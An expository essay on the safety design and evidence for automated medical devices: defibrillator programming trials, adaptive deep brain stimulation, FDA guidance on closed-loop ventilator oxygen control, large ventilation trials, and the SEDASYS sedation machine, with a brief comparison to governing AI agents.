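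Treatment for genuine ventricular tachycardia fell too. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) interprets this as a sign that the older settings had been treating many slower episodes that would have stopped by themselves. It also calls the results hypothesis-generating, and Boston Scientific, which makes defibrillators, funded the trial. But a second trial, ADVANCE III, had similar results in 1,902 patients. Inappropriate shocks fell from 11.6 to 5.1 per 100 patient-years when devices waited for 30 of 40 fast beats instead of 18 of 24, with no increase in fainting or deaths.

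Making a defibrillator wait longer before it treats can also harm patients. In an editorial on MADIT-RIT, quoted in Stuart's *AHA: Patients benefit with changes in ICD programming*, Bruce Wilkoff of the Cleveland Clinic accepted that waiting for certainty would miss some important rhythms but still expected it to save lives overall. Stiles and colleagues later acknowledged reports of patients who came to harm with the recommended settings. They revised some settings but argued that trials and large registries should count for more than individual cases, because a device's memory holds a detailed record of a deadly rhythm it failed to treat, while a patient spared a needless shock never finds out. The same reasoning applies to any automatic treatment, so anyone who adjusts a device only in response to incident reports will tend to make it act too readily.

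The rate of inappropriate shocks depends on the type of device. Boersma, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year*, put it at about 2.5% to 5% of patients in the first year for single-chamber devices with a wire through a vein, based on trials with modern programming. Their own registry covers a newer device whose wire lies under the breastbone. Its shocks ended all 61 separate dangerous episodes they were used to treat, but an estimated 7.1% of patients had an inappropriate shock within a year. In about 40% of the episodes with inappropriate shocks, the device had picked up electrical signals from outside the heart.

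In *Incidence and risk factors for first and recurrent ICD shock therapy*, Frodi, Diederichsen and colleagues (2024) found a lower rate among 2,998 patients at a Copenhagen hospital, about one first inappropriate shock per 200 patient-years. Over roughly four years, one in 36 patients who received their implant from 2010 to 2015 had such a shock, compared with one in 86 of those who received it later. Programming probably explains only part of that fall, because appropriate shocks also became rarer. Children have inappropriate shocks more often, with 22% affected in the 14-year study *Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillators in Children*, though the number dropped quickly after clinicians changed the settings in 2013 and 2014.

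Even a heart-rate zone meant only for recording can affect treatment. The case report *Inappropriate ICD Shocks* describes a 62-year-old man whose defibrillator had a monitoring zone starting at 120 beats a minute. His fast rhythm stopped while the device was charging, but it shocked him anyway. The report's subtitle, "When Monitoring Zones Do More Than Monitor", suggests that the zone caused the shock, presumably because the device did not count beats in that zone as a return to normal.

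### Are defibrillators a model for AI?

Modi (2026), in *Beyond Terminator Narratives*, argues that medicine already knows how to govern software that acts by itself, because it has done so with defibrillators. Modi attributes doctors' acceptance of these devices, despite uncertain rhythm detection, to the boundaries around them. Clinicians can program the zones and override the device, treatment escalates in steps, and the device's records are open to inspection. Manufacturers, clinicians and health systems also have clearly divided responsibilities. Modi wants the same for AI agents, with a defined clinical scope, monitoring for declining performance and a plan for unexpected outputs.

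The history of MADIT-RIT supports part of this. Because the limits were a few numbers, researchers could compare one set with another, and clinics could then reprogram devices that were already implanted. But programmable limits can't be relied on to protect patients until someone has tested them. Clinicians had also set the conventional limits, and one in five patients with those settings received inappropriate therapy.

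Modi calls this "supervised autonomy", but no clinician is watching when the device delivers a shock, so it is autonomous control. The clinician's override is mostly the ability to change the settings afterwards. That works for a defibrillator because it has one task and fixed logic. It reads the heart's electrical signal and picks from a short list of treatments. An AI agent that reads medical records and orders drugs has far more ways to go wrong, and a clinician could not list limits for all of them. Retraining may also change how it behaves. Its log can record inputs and outputs, but often not the reasons for its decisions.

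Modi's comparison best suits the learned systems that are narrow and frozen. AbuBaha and colleagues suggest a design in which a learned model proposes a treatment and a supervisor built on fixed rules blocks anything outside approved bounds. This would prevent an excessive pacing rate, but not a failure to deliver a needed shock. To prevent that, the device would have to keep running the old detection rules alongside the model and let them trigger a shock even when the model doesn't propose one.

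### AI that sorts heart recordings

AI has been easier to introduce into implanted heart monitors, which can't treat anything. Each monitor is a small recorder under the skin. It saves a stretch of the heart's signal when a simple rule flags a possible problem, and sends it to a clinic for staff to review. Many of the flags are false, so AI can sort the recordings first and remove those that look harmless. The AI's role is limited to observation, but it now influences which recordings clinicians see.

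In a hypothetical clinic, 100 of 1,000 recordings show a real problem. The AI removes three-quarters of the false ones and, by mistake, 1% of the real ones. Staff then review 324 recordings instead of 1,000, but miss one real episode. If that episode was atrial fibrillation, the monitor will probably record another, so the usual result is a later diagnosis. The delay still matters, because untreated atrial fibrillation can cause a stroke. But if a defibrillator used a model with the same 1% error to withhold shocks, one in every 100 people in ventricular fibrillation would go without a shock that could save them.

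The clinic also won't discover the lost episode unless someone checks a sample of the discarded recordings. A figure for false alerts removed therefore means little without one for real episodes lost, which is harder to obtain.

### Brain stimulation that follows the patient

In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon places electrodes in an area deep in the brain that controls movement and connects them to a stimulator under the skin. The treatment eases the slowness, stiffness and tremor of Parkinson's disease. Conventional stimulators deliver the same current all day, although symptoms come and go as each dose of medication takes effect and wears off. A current that is right when medication is low may be too much when medication peaks, and may cause involuntary movements called dyskinesia.

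Adaptive stimulation adjusts the current in response to a signal from the brain. The electrodes that deliver the current also pick up the combined electrical activity of nearby cells. In many patients, activity between about 13 and 30 cycles a second, the beta band, grows stronger when symptoms return. *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024) describes how clinicians set up Medtronic's system. The setup allowed a slightly wider range, 8 to 30 cycles a second, and the software tracked a narrow band around the patient's strongest peak.

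The clinician first finds an upper and a lower limit for the current. The upper limit is the highest current that safely controls symptoms while the patient is off medication, with as few side effects as possible. The lower limit is the lowest current that still controls symptoms while the patient is on medication. Earlier experiments let the current fall to zero, and in at least one of them symptoms sometimes came back.

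The clinician then uses these two currents to set the signal thresholds. With the patient off medication and the current at its lower limit, the average brain signal over 30 seconds becomes the upper threshold. The average with the current at its upper limit becomes the lower threshold. In the dual-threshold mode, the software raises the current when the signal is above the upper threshold, lowers it when the signal is below the lower one, and otherwise keeps it constant. By default, the current takes 2.5 minutes to ramp up and 5 minutes to ramp down. A faster single-threshold mode moves the current between the two limits in a quarter of a second.

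The brain signal is about a millionth of a volt, and interference from heartbeats or movement can mask it. Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, judge the built-in protections against this interference to be inadequate. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease* reports that interference caused wrong adjustments in a study of eight patients on the commercial system, though six chose to keep the adaptive mode.

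### Recording first, control five years later

Medtronic introduced the stimulator, the Percept PC, in 2020. It could record the brain signal while stimulating and store ten-minute averages for up to 60 days, so clinicians could see how the signal behaved while patients were at home. The device also contained a locked function for adjusting the current automatically. Medtronic (2025) announced European approval of this adaptive function on 13 January 2025 and FDA approval on 24 February. By then, according to Citeline's *Medtronic Widens Parkinson’s aDBS Opportunity With Key US Approvals*, more than 40,000 people had a Percept device in which a clinician could switch on the function wirelessly, without new surgery.

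Medtronic told Healio that the approval rested on a trial called ADAPT-PD (*FDA approves first adaptive deep brain stimulation system for Parkinson’s disease*, 2025). The results appeared in a journal in September, seven months after the approval. The trial enrolled 68 people in the United States, Canada and Europe who were already doing well on constant stimulation. Eleven had no usable recording of the brain signal, mostly because of interference, and others left before the main test. Clinicians spent up to two months adjusting the settings for those who remained. Patients who tolerated both adaptive modes then used each for 30 days, in random order and without knowing which was which.

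*Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) compared adaptive with constant stimulation, using patients' diaries to count the hours a day they had symptoms under control and no troublesome dyskinesia. Patients met the goal if they had less than two fewer such hours a day with adaptive stimulation. In the dual-threshold mode 91% of 40 patients met it, and in the single-threshold mode 79% of 35 did. The trial needed only half of patients to meet the goal to count as a success. Nearly all side effects of stimulation cleared up during the adjustment period, and there were no serious problems with the device over the following ten months.

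These results are good evidence that carefully selected patients can tolerate the adaptive modes, but weaker evidence that adaptive stimulation is better than constant stimulation. The researchers chose the two-hour margin after the trial had begun, and a patient could lose an hour and a half of good time every day and still count as a success. Patients tried constant stimulation first and knew they were on it, so only the comparison between the two adaptive modes was randomized and blinded. Koeglsperger and colleagues put the average gain in the dual-threshold mode at about 1.4 hours a day, but while 22 patients did better with it than with constant stimulation, 13 did worse.

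### When limits can replace approval

A defibrillator and an adaptive brain stimulator both act without a clinician approving each action, but the reasons for allowing this differ between the two. A wrong shock from a defibrillator can do harm whatever limits the clinician sets. Doctors accept that risk because there is no time to consult anyone before a shock, and because trials in thousands of patients show which settings do more good than harm.

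Parkinson's symptoms are rarely too urgent to wait for a clinician, so lack of time is a poor argument for adaptive stimulation. A better one is that the software can only choose a current between two that a clinician has already tried on that patient. If it chooses badly, the patient may be uncomfortable for a few hours. These limits don't remove all risk, because clinicians find the upper one while the patient is off medication. Interference that drove the current up just as a dose of medication peaked could probably still cause dyskinesia.

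Limits of this kind work because the effect of the current doesn't build up the way insulin does. When the effects of repeated actions can add up, the limit has to cover the total. *Principles of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation* (Marks, van Rheede and colleagues, 2025) describes an epilepsy implant, approved in the United States in 2013, that stimulates the brain when it detects the start of a seizure. It can give at most five treatments in a row for one event, and the clinician also caps the number of events it treats in a day.

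The brain stimulator also has a good fallback, because patients in ADAPT-PD could return at any time to the constant settings that had worked for them before. A defibrillator has no equivalent, since switching it off leaves the patient unprotected. Marks and colleagues add that automatic adjustment doesn't reduce the clinical team's responsibility. The team still has to set the limits, read the device's logs and see the patient regularly.

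A developer could replace the stimulator's thresholds with a learned model and keep much of this protection if separate software or hardware enforced the clinician's limits. Doing the same in a defibrillator would be far riskier, because the model could fail to deliver a shock the patient needs. The developer would need a trial at least as large as MADIT-RIT to show that the model's decisions were right.

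## Ventilators: the design conditions for automatic control

A ventilator pushes air and extra oxygen into the lungs of someone who can't breathe well enough alone. Room air is 21% oxygen, and the machine can deliver anywhere from 21% to 100%. A nurse usually chooses the oxygen level by watching a pulse oximeter, a probe that shines light through a finger or a baby's foot to estimate oxygen saturation. Saturation is the share of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. Some ventilators now read the oximeter and adjust the oxygen automatically.

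The case for automating oxygen control is clearest in babies born before 28 weeks. They breathe irregularly, so their oxygen saturation keeps rising and falling. Too little oxygen can kill them or injure the brain, while too much damages the lungs and the retina. *Statistical analysis plan for the FiO2-C trial* (König, Stauch and colleagues, 2024) cites research suggesting that these babies may spend only about 30% of the time in the intended saturation range, because nurses can't adjust the oxygen often enough.

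Even with a nurse nearby, nobody watches every change a ventilator makes when it adjusts oxygen automatically, so between alarms its control is in practice autonomous rather than supervised. The FDA's nonbinding 2023 guidance on closed-loop control sets out what a manufacturer should work out before allowing such autonomy.

### Hazards from the patient, the device and the staff

A few extra percentage points of oxygen may be enough for one baby but do almost nothing for another whose lung has partly collapsed. Turning the baby or clearing its airway also changes the saturation. The FDA asks manufacturers to compare the information the controller receives with what clinicians normally use. A nurse who sees a saturation reading of 82% also looks at the baby's colour and chest, and may find a blocked breathing tube. A controller that receives only the saturation reading will add oxygen and leave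 the tube blocked.

Device hazards include electrical noise, delays, cyberattacks and a gas blender that doesn't deliver the amount ordered. If a company builds an existing oximeter into its ventilator, the FDA recommends that it check the oximeter's recalls and injury reports. An oximeter accurate enough for a bedside display, where a nurse can recheck an odd reading before acting on it, may not be accurate enough for a controller.

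Staff may also trust the automation too much. The FDA cautions that the resulting errors can't always be predicted before people use the device in realistic conditions, so it recommends that clinical studies record what staff do when a fault occurs and automatic control stops.

### From switching on to handing back

Entrance criteria are the information a device needs before automatic control can begin. For this ventilator they might be a target range, a starting oxygen setting and several minutes of steady oximeter signal. Some patients should never be put under automatic control. A large trial of automatic ventilation, reviewed in The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, excluded people whose oximeter readings were unreliable, for example because of carbon monoxide or sickle cell disease.

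The FDA uses "exit criteria" to mean the information the device gives staff when automatic control ends. For a ventilator, that would include the patient's recent oxygen saturation, the oxygen setting and the reason automatic control stopped. A nurse told only that automatic mode is off has to work out what happened in the last hour before doing anything useful.

Doctors want to control the oxygen saturation of arterial blood, but measuring it takes a blood sample, so while the loop runs the controller relies on an oximeter's estimate. Oximeters can be less accurate at low saturations, when the controller has to make its largest changes. The FDA wants manufacturers to measure that error and the sensor's delay in the intended patients, and to decide how the controller responds to a poor signal. One possible check is to compare the pulse rate in the oximeter signal with the rate from a heart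 monitor, since a mismatch suggests that the saturation reading is unreliable.

The next protection limits what the ventilator can deliver, whatever the controller's output. The FDA gives the example of never delivering less than 21% oxygen. A designer can also set a maximum and limit how fast the setting changes and how much is given over time. The registry entry *Automatic Oxygen Control (SPOC) in Preterm Infants* (2018) describes a revised controller with a maximum that the user can set. This version also returns faster to the baby's baseline (the average oxygen over the previous five minutes) and waits longer before going below it.

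A ventilator's fallback mode must keep the patient breathing, so it can't switch the machine off. One option is to stop the automatic adjustment and continue at a preset level of oxygen. The FDA says fallback must not interfere with staff taking over, and that its design should allow for the time they need to react.

Falling back to manual control is an ordinary part of using these ventilators. In *Use of a fully closed-loop ventilation mode in long-term ventilated ICU patients*, the oxygen controller was off for a day in seven patients because of a poor oximeter signal. *Feasibility study on full closed-loop control ventilation (IntelliVent-ASV™) in ICU patients* found that automatic ventilation could run for 95% of the total ventilation time, which would leave staff managing the patient by hand for more than an hour a day. The head of research at the ventilator's manufacturer, Hamilton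 Medical, took part in that study.

A fallback mode can itself also be dangerous. Respiratory Therapy describes a fault in some software versions of the Hamilton-C6 ventilator. A nurse presses the oxygen enrichment key and disconnects the patient to suction the airway. Meanwhile, a kinked tube causes a sensor error, and the ventilator enters its sensor fail mode. When the nurse reconnects the patient, ventilation may not restart. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA put the recall, which could affect 68 machines, in its most serious class. Staff could restart ventilation in four ways, but first they had to understand what had happened. Testing the fallback mode and the suction procedure separately could miss this fault.

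A good controller can hide a patient's deterioration, so alarms need rethinking too. Suppose a baby's lungs worsen overnight and the ventilator raises the oxygen from 30% to 70% to compensate. The baby's oxygen saturation stays at 93%, so the saturation alarm never sounds. A nurse adjusting the oxygen by hand would have noticed the repeated increases. The FDA therefore recommends displaying current and past treatment, with alarms on the treatment itself where necessary. It also recommends a warning when the controller nears its limits, and a log of mode changes and staff interventions that investigators can use after an injury.

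### A slipped probe

Suppose a premature baby is receiving 30% oxygen, with a target blood oxygen saturation of 91% to 95% (all figures are illustrative). The baby's true saturation is 96%, so the oxygen should be reduced slightly. Then the probe slips and reads 82%.

A naive controller applies this rule once a minute:

new oxygen setting = old setting + (93 − reading)

The reading is 11 points short of 93%, so the controller adds 11 points of oxygen. Normally the extra oxygen would raise the next reading, and the next step would be smaller. But the slipped probe reads 82% whatever the ventilator does, so the controller adds another 11 points every minute until it is delivering 100% oxygen.

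| Minute | Oximeter reading | True saturation with naive controller | Oxygen: naive controller | Oxygen: rise limited to 2 points a minute | Oxygen: ceiling of 50% | Oxygen: signal check and fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 96% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 82% | 98% | 41% | 32% | 41% | 30%, alarm sounds |
| 2 | 82% | 99% | 52% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| 3 | 82% | 100% | 63% | 36% | 50% | 30% |
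| 5 | 82% | 100% | 85% | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| 7 | 82% | 100% | 100% | 44% | 50% | 30% |
| 10 | 82% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 30% |

Saturation can't exceed 100%, but the pressure of oxygen in the blood keeps rising after that, and so does the danger to the retina. If a nurse replaces the probe at minute 5, the reading jumps to 100% and the controller starts lowering the inspired oxygen by 7 percentage points a minute, but it still needs about eight minutes to get back to 30%.

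Limiting how fast the controller can raise oxygen reduces the harm from a slipped probe but delays treatment in a real emergency. If the 82% reading were true and the baby needed 45% oxygen, the naive controller would pass that level in two minutes, while the limited one would take eight. König and colleagues cite studies linking episodes of low oxygen, particularly those longer than 60 seconds, to later death and disability. A limit strict enough to make a slipped probe harmless could therefore injure babies whose saturation really falls, by delaying the oxygen they need.

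The 50% ceiling lets the controller respond quickly up to that point and then stops the overdose from growing. It also provides a warning, because if the controller reaches the ceiling and the reading stays at 82%, the controller is evidently not working. A nurse can then replace the probe or, if the baby does need more oxygen, raise the ceiling.

In the table, the signal check does best because it catches the fault within a minute. But it could also reject a true reading, and then the baby would stay at 82% until someone came, so any pause to check the signal has to be short and the alarm has to be urgent.

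If a fault is detected late, the ventilator's recent settings may already be wrong. If the check detects the fault at minute 3 and the ventilator holds its current setting, the baby stays on 63% oxygen. Averaging the last five settings gives 43%, because three of them are already wrong. The ventilator therefore has to store the setting from before the signal went bad and fall back to it. It also needs the ceiling on oxygen, in case the check misses the fault altogether.

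Suppose the probe reads 98% when the baby's oxygen saturation is 85%. The controller lowers the delivered oxygen step by step to 21%. The FDA's example of a minimum only stops the controller from going below room air, but this baby needed at least 30%. An alarm that uses the same probe would not sound. A second sensor would help, as would a minimum set by the clinician for this baby.

### Testing the loop

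Mathematical analysis can show whether a loop settles on its target or swings around it. Suppose the controller adds *k* points of oxygen for each point of shortfall, and each extra point of oxygen raises the saturation by *g* points. Then:

next shortfall = (1 − *kg*) × present shortfall

The naive controller has *k* = 1, so if *g* is 0.5, the shortfall halves every minute. If *kg* is more than 2, each correction overshoots by more than the error it corrects, and the swings grow. If each reading arrives a minute late, the controller subtracts *kg* times the previous shortfall from the present one, which lowers the limit for *kg* from 2 to 1. With *kg* at 0.5, a patient could then respond up to twice as strongly as expected before the loop became unstable. Engineers call that factor of two the gain margin. With the slipped probe, the reading doesn't respond to oxygen, so *g* is zero and the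 shortfall never shrinks.

In real lungs, *g* isn't constant. In the table, an 11-point increase in oxygen first raises the saturation by two points, but a later increase of the same size doesn't raise it at all. The FDA accepts this kind of analysis but asks manufacturers to explain how their simplifications affect the result.

Simulated patients, which are computer models of the lungs and blood, can be more realistic. Testers can run thousands of cases on them, with the probe slipping at every possible moment. The FDA generally expects the model used for testing to differ from the one used to design the controller, because otherwise both could contain the same mistake. The manufacturer should also check the model's predictions against data that wasn't used to build it.

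Hardware-in-the-loop testing uses a real ventilator with a simulated patient. A sensor measures the gas the ventilator delivers, a computer calculates the effect on the patient, and a signal generator feeds the result back to the oximeter input. This can expose a slow gas blender that a purely virtual test would treat as instant. The test equipment adds its own delays, so the manufacturer has to measure those too.

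Animal tests are for questions that analysis, bench tests and clinical studies can't answer. The manufacturer has to justify the choice of animal, explain how its response differs from a patient's, and write the acceptance criteria before the test. A lamb with injured lungs, for instance, might reveal an interaction between two organs that the computer model left out. The FDA supports replacing animal tests where another suitable method exists.

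If the instructions tell a nurse to recognise a slipped probe and take over, the FDA wants human-factors tests to show that nurses do this reliably enough for it to count as a protection. Testers can use a simulated ward, but the agency accepts that some errors may only appear in real care. It also suggests that staff experience failed alarms and their own complacency in training before they face them with a patient.

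The guidance sets no pass mark for any of these tests and gives no specific recommendations on clinical trials. Companies propose their own specifications and discuss them with the agency, which leaves much of the safety case to negotiation.

### Why two safe devices can be unsafe together

In September 2025 NOxBOX, which makes equipment for delivering inhaled nitric oxide, warned hospitals about using its NOxBOXi system with a particular jet ventilator. Nitric oxide relaxes the blood vessels of the lungs. The FDA's *Alert* explains that the NOxBOXi's flow sensor needs at least half a litre of gas a minute, and that the jet ventilator can supply less when its driving pressure is low. A flow that suits the ventilator's own purpose can therefore be too low for the sensor. Customers reported that measured nitric oxide differed from the set dose by more than 20%. By 28 August the company had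 reported three serious injuries and no deaths.

An oxygen loop assembled from separate products could fail in similar ways. A monitor that averages its readings over a minute to avoid false alarms may be safe as a display, but if it is connected to a controller designed for instant readings, the averaging adds a delay that can make the loop unstable. One device may also send the oxygen concentration as a fraction, such as 0.30, to another that expects a percentage. The FDA addresses the same problem in insulin delivery, where it clears pumps, sensors and algorithms separately.

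For ventilators and other closed-loop devices, the FDA points manufacturers to three standards. One of them, IEC 60601-1-10, sets requirements for analysing, designing and testing a controller that adjusts something measured in the patient (IEC, 2020). The manufacturer specifies, among other things, how quickly oxygen saturation should reach its target, how far it may overshoot and how long it may take to settle.

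AAMI 2700-1 covers the "integrated clinical environment", in which different kinds of equipment form one system around a single patient. A companion standard, AAMI 2700-2-1, covers the data log.

In 2019, AAMI and the safety organisation UL published AAMI/UL 2800-1, which covers the safety and security of connected devices from development through assembly to use (AAMI, 2019). The slides *Promoting Safe Medical Device Interoperability* list its aims, including identifying the right patient, verifying that each component is genuine, failing safely and tracing an injury to its cause. According to Health Data Management's *Interoperable Medical Device Safety Standards Making Headway*, earlier standards work had begun to define how to connect devices but lacked a way to test and certify them. UL Standards & Engagement (2022) split the standard into several parts without changing its technical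 content.

A standard can require a company to look for mismatches like the NOxBOXi's, but the company can find them only in the combinations it tests. Hospitals buy equipment over many years and connect it in combinations that no manufacturer has tested.

### What a learned controller leaves unproved

The FDA's guidance gives no specific recommendations on machine learning, so it refers manufacturers of controllers that use it to the agency's Q-Submission process, where they can ask for feedback on a design and test plan before they apply. Manufacturers should still describe the model, how they trained it, and how well the patients in the training data represent those who will use the device. The IEC standard expressly covers neural networks, but following a careful development process doesn't prove that the network is safe.

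If a company replaces the naive rule with a neural network, it can keep the 21% minimum, the ceiling, the signal check and the fallback mode, just as a brain stimulator could keep its limits on electrical current. These safeguards would stop the network from giving 90% oxygen, but it could still choose a poor level between 21% and 50%.

Stability is harder to analyze for a neural network than for the naive rule. One number, *k*, describes how the naive rule reacts to any shortfall, but a network's reaction can differ with every combination of inputs, so showing that it is stable in one situation is little evidence that it is stable in another. Engineers can sometimes prove limits on how a small network behaves, but a proof about the whole loop also needs a correct model of the patient.

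A network trained on a simulator may learn that simulator's quirks, and a good score on the same simulator would then be little evidence that it works on real patients. Training on hospital records avoids this but introduces a mismatch in timing. The FDA gives the example of a rule that clinicians tested with hourly adjustments but a controller applies more often. Nurses' records likewise contain little evidence about the effects of changing the oxygen every few seconds.

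The slipped probe is also harder to plan for with a network. The naive rule adds 11 points a minute, so a designer can choose a ceiling based on that rate. Testers can try many slipped probes on a network and still not know whether they have found the worst one.

### Better control, but no clear gain for patients

Small trials show that conventional controllers keep oxygen saturation in range better than staff do. Kaltsogianni, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Closed‐loop automated oxygen control in late preterm and term, ventilated infants*, randomly assigned 40 babies to automatic or manual oxygen control. Automatic control increased the time in the target range by 32% and reduced the time above it by 20%. In 24 adults with severe lung injury, *Comparison of an entirely automated ventilation mode, Intellivent-ASV, with conventional ventilation* found that saturation was in the best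 zone 78% of the time with automation and 44% without it. Staff made a median of 2 manual adjustments in 48 hours with automation, compared with 17 without it.

Time in range matters only if it leads to fewer deaths, less disability or a shorter illness. Two large trials published in March 2026 tested whether it does.

The ACTiVE trial, reported in *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026), took place in seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland. It tested INTELLiVENT-ASV, an automatic system that adjusts breathing support as well as oxygen. For each of the 1,201 adults analysed, the researchers counted how many of the first 28 days the patient was alive and off the ventilator. The median was 16.7 days with automation and 16.3 with conventional ventilation, a difference that chance could easily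 explain.

The Bottom Line reports that by day 28, 37.2% of patients in the automatic group and 36.5% in the conventional group had died. Severe low oxygen was less common with automation, at 16.0% against 21.1%, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons. Ventilation settings were also better on a predefined scale, though only 13% of patients had enough data to measure this.

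The review's conclusion that ACTiVE establishes the safety of automatic ventilation is a little strong, since the result is compatible with a risk of death anywhere from 14% lower to 25% higher. The comparison group also received unusually careful treatment, with strict protocols and checks at least three times a day on whether patients could come off the ventilator. Automation might help more in hospitals that can't provide such care, but the trial didn't test this.

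*Automatic versus manual control of oxygen and neonatal clinical outcomes* (Franz, Maiwald and colleagues, 2026) reports the FiO2-C trial, which compared automatic with manual control of oxygen alone in 1,082 extremely premature babies at 32 hospitals in China, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK. The main outcome, which combined death, serious bowel disease, chronic lung disease and severe damage to the retina, occurred in 39% of babies with automatic control and 41% with manual control. In each group, 9% of babies died.

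The trial's target was 2,340 babies, but it stopped early because recruitment was too slow. Its result is compatible with anything from 35% lower to 24% higher odds of a bad outcome, so it could have missed a worthwhile benefit or a real harm. König and colleagues also planned a separate analysis of death and disability at age two, which matters because some effects of low oxygen on the brain don't show up earlier.

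The hospitals used three makes of ventilator. Andreas Flemmer, one of the investigators, reports in LMU Munich's *Automated ventilation systems in neonatology* (2026) that the make used in Munich reduced dangerous lung complications by 35%. If that is right, the combined result hides a large difference between algorithms. But the best of three results often looks good partly by luck, so the Munich make needs its own trial.

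The oxygen saturation target may also be part of the explanation. Earlier trials that König and colleagues summarise compared a range of 91% to 95% with one of 85% to 89%. The higher range seemed to reduce deaths but increased severe eye disease, so the choice of range is a compromise even if a controller keeps the baby within it perfectly.

Franz and colleagues suggest that hospitals might consider long-term automatic oxygen control a safe way to reduce staff workload. They also report four serious software incidents, with no apparent harm to the babies, and call for the algorithms to be tested before routine use. The evidence that automatic control saves nurses' time is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves babies' health. Saving time is still a reasonable case for using it, provided the hospital keeps enough nurses to respond when automatic control stops.

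Learned policies for setting a ventilator are much further behind. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (Hadweh, Niset and colleagues, 2025) describes a system by Peine and colleagues that uses reinforcement learning to recommend ventilator pressures. The system appeared to achieve better oxygen levels than standard care with less harmful pressure, but only in a retrospective analysis of patients clinicians had already treated. The review found that, as of June 2025, most AI applications in ventilation remained in research or limited deployment, and it gave no prospective results for Peine's system. ACTiVE can't supply that evidence, because it tested INTELLiVENT-ASV, which uses published formulas to choose the breathing pattern with the least effort and strain on the lungs. Engineers can inspect those formulas in a way they can't inspect a learned policy.

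## The SEDASYS sedation machine: control permitted only with the right staff present

SEDASYS was a machine that gave the sedative propofol during endoscopy. Ethicon Endo-Surgery, part of Johnson & Johnson, designed it so that a gastroenterologist and a nurse could use propofol without an anaesthetist (here, either a doctor or a specialist nurse). Automatic oxygen control on a ventilator does not change staffing in this way, because patients in intensive care have nurses nearby anyway. The FDA refused to approve SEDASYS in 2010, then approved it in 2013 on condition that an anaesthetist was close by. The company withdrew it in 2016.

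The machine sedated patients during colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel, and upper endoscopy, in which the camera goes down the throat. An American gastroenterologist could otherwise have a nurse give midazolam and an opioid, or bring in an anaesthetist to give propofol. Propofol wears off faster, but slightly too much can stop a patient breathing, and its US label restricts it to people trained in general anaesthesia. In Ready's *Automation and Anesthesia* (2015), Soeren Mattke of the RAND Corporation calls SEDASYS "a patch" around that restriction, because it let other staff use the drug without a change to the label.

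### What the machine did and what it left to people

The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2013) describes the design. The doctor chose a starting rate of up to 75 micrograms of propofol per kilogram of body weight per minute. The machine calculated an initial dose, gave it over three minutes and then continued at the chosen rate. It tracked oxygen saturation, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. It also tested whether the patient was still responsive, using a voice and a vibrating handset to prompt the patient to squeeze. If the patient responded slowly, the machine limited how far anyone could raise the rate.

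If oxygen saturation fell to 92%, the machine paused the propofol, then restarted it at a lower rate once the reading recovered. If saturation fell to 85% or the patient stopped breathing, it stopped the drug until a clinician restarted it. It also increased the patient's oxygen supply. Heart rate and blood pressure alarms did not change the dose, because something other than propofol, such as a fainting reflex, might have triggered them.

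The SEDASYS software could automatically lower the infusion rate in response to its readings, but could never raise it. It was therefore a closed loop that worked in one direction, like an insulin pump that can suspend insulin but not add any. Lin, La Selva and colleagues (2017) say in *One year experience with computer-assisted propofol sedation for colonoscopy* that it was not a closed loop, because it could not raise the rate. Its role was supervised action, with staff responsible for deepening the sedation and for rescuing a patient whose airway had closed.

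Staff could also press a button for an extra dose of 0.25 milligrams per kilogram, but had to wait 90 seconds between doses. Lin and colleagues write that low oxygen or a poor response blocked these doses, but according to the FDA, the machine only warned the clinician, and only the 90-second wait prevented another dose. Pressing the button at every opportunity would have added about 167 micrograms per kilogram per minute, more than twice the highest starting rate. In the main trial, staff used the button in 77% of colonoscopies, and it supplied 27% of the propofol.

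### The trial and the first refusal

Ethicon removed the anaesthesiologist in stages. In two early studies with 96 patients, the machine was operated first by an anaesthesiologist, then by a gastroenterologist and nurse with an anaesthesiologist present. The main trial, in 2007, had no anaesthesiologist. It randomly assigned 1,000 adults at eight centres to SEDASYS or to midazolam and an opioid. In both groups, a nurse with no training in general anaesthesia gave the sedation under a gastroenterologist's direction. The main outcome was a score combining how often, how far and for how long oxygen saturation fell below 90%.

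| Result | SEDASYS | Midazolam and opioid |
|---|---|---|
| Low-oxygen score, colonoscopy | 17.8 | 98.8 |
| Low-oxygen score, upper endoscopy | 38.6 | 60.2 |
| Patients with low oxygen, colonoscopy | 5% | 15% |
| Patients with low oxygen, upper endoscopy | 12% | 17% |
| Mean recovery time, colonoscopy | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Patients sedated more deeply than intended | 12 of 496 | 5 of 504 |
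| Of these, patients who reached general anaesthesia | 5 | 1 |

The improvement in the score was statistically significant for colonoscopy but not for upper endoscopy. Breathing pauses of more than 30 seconds were about equally common in both groups, so some of the benefit probably came from the machine's automatic extra oxygen rather than from better dosing. The team that published the trial (Pambianco, Vargo and colleagues, 2011) included an Ethicon employee.

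In May 2009 an FDA advisory panel voted 8 to 2 for approval with conditions. The agency nevertheless told Ethicon in February 2010 that it could not approve the machine, and formally denied approval in October. The FDA's *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System; Ethicon Endo-Surgery, Incorporated's Petition for Review* (2011) sets out the dispute. The agency considered the cases of excessive sedation a "serious safety signal". Ethicon replied that none of its five patients who reached general anaesthesia had stopped breathing or run low on oxygen. With so few cases, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about one time in five even if both methods were equally risky.

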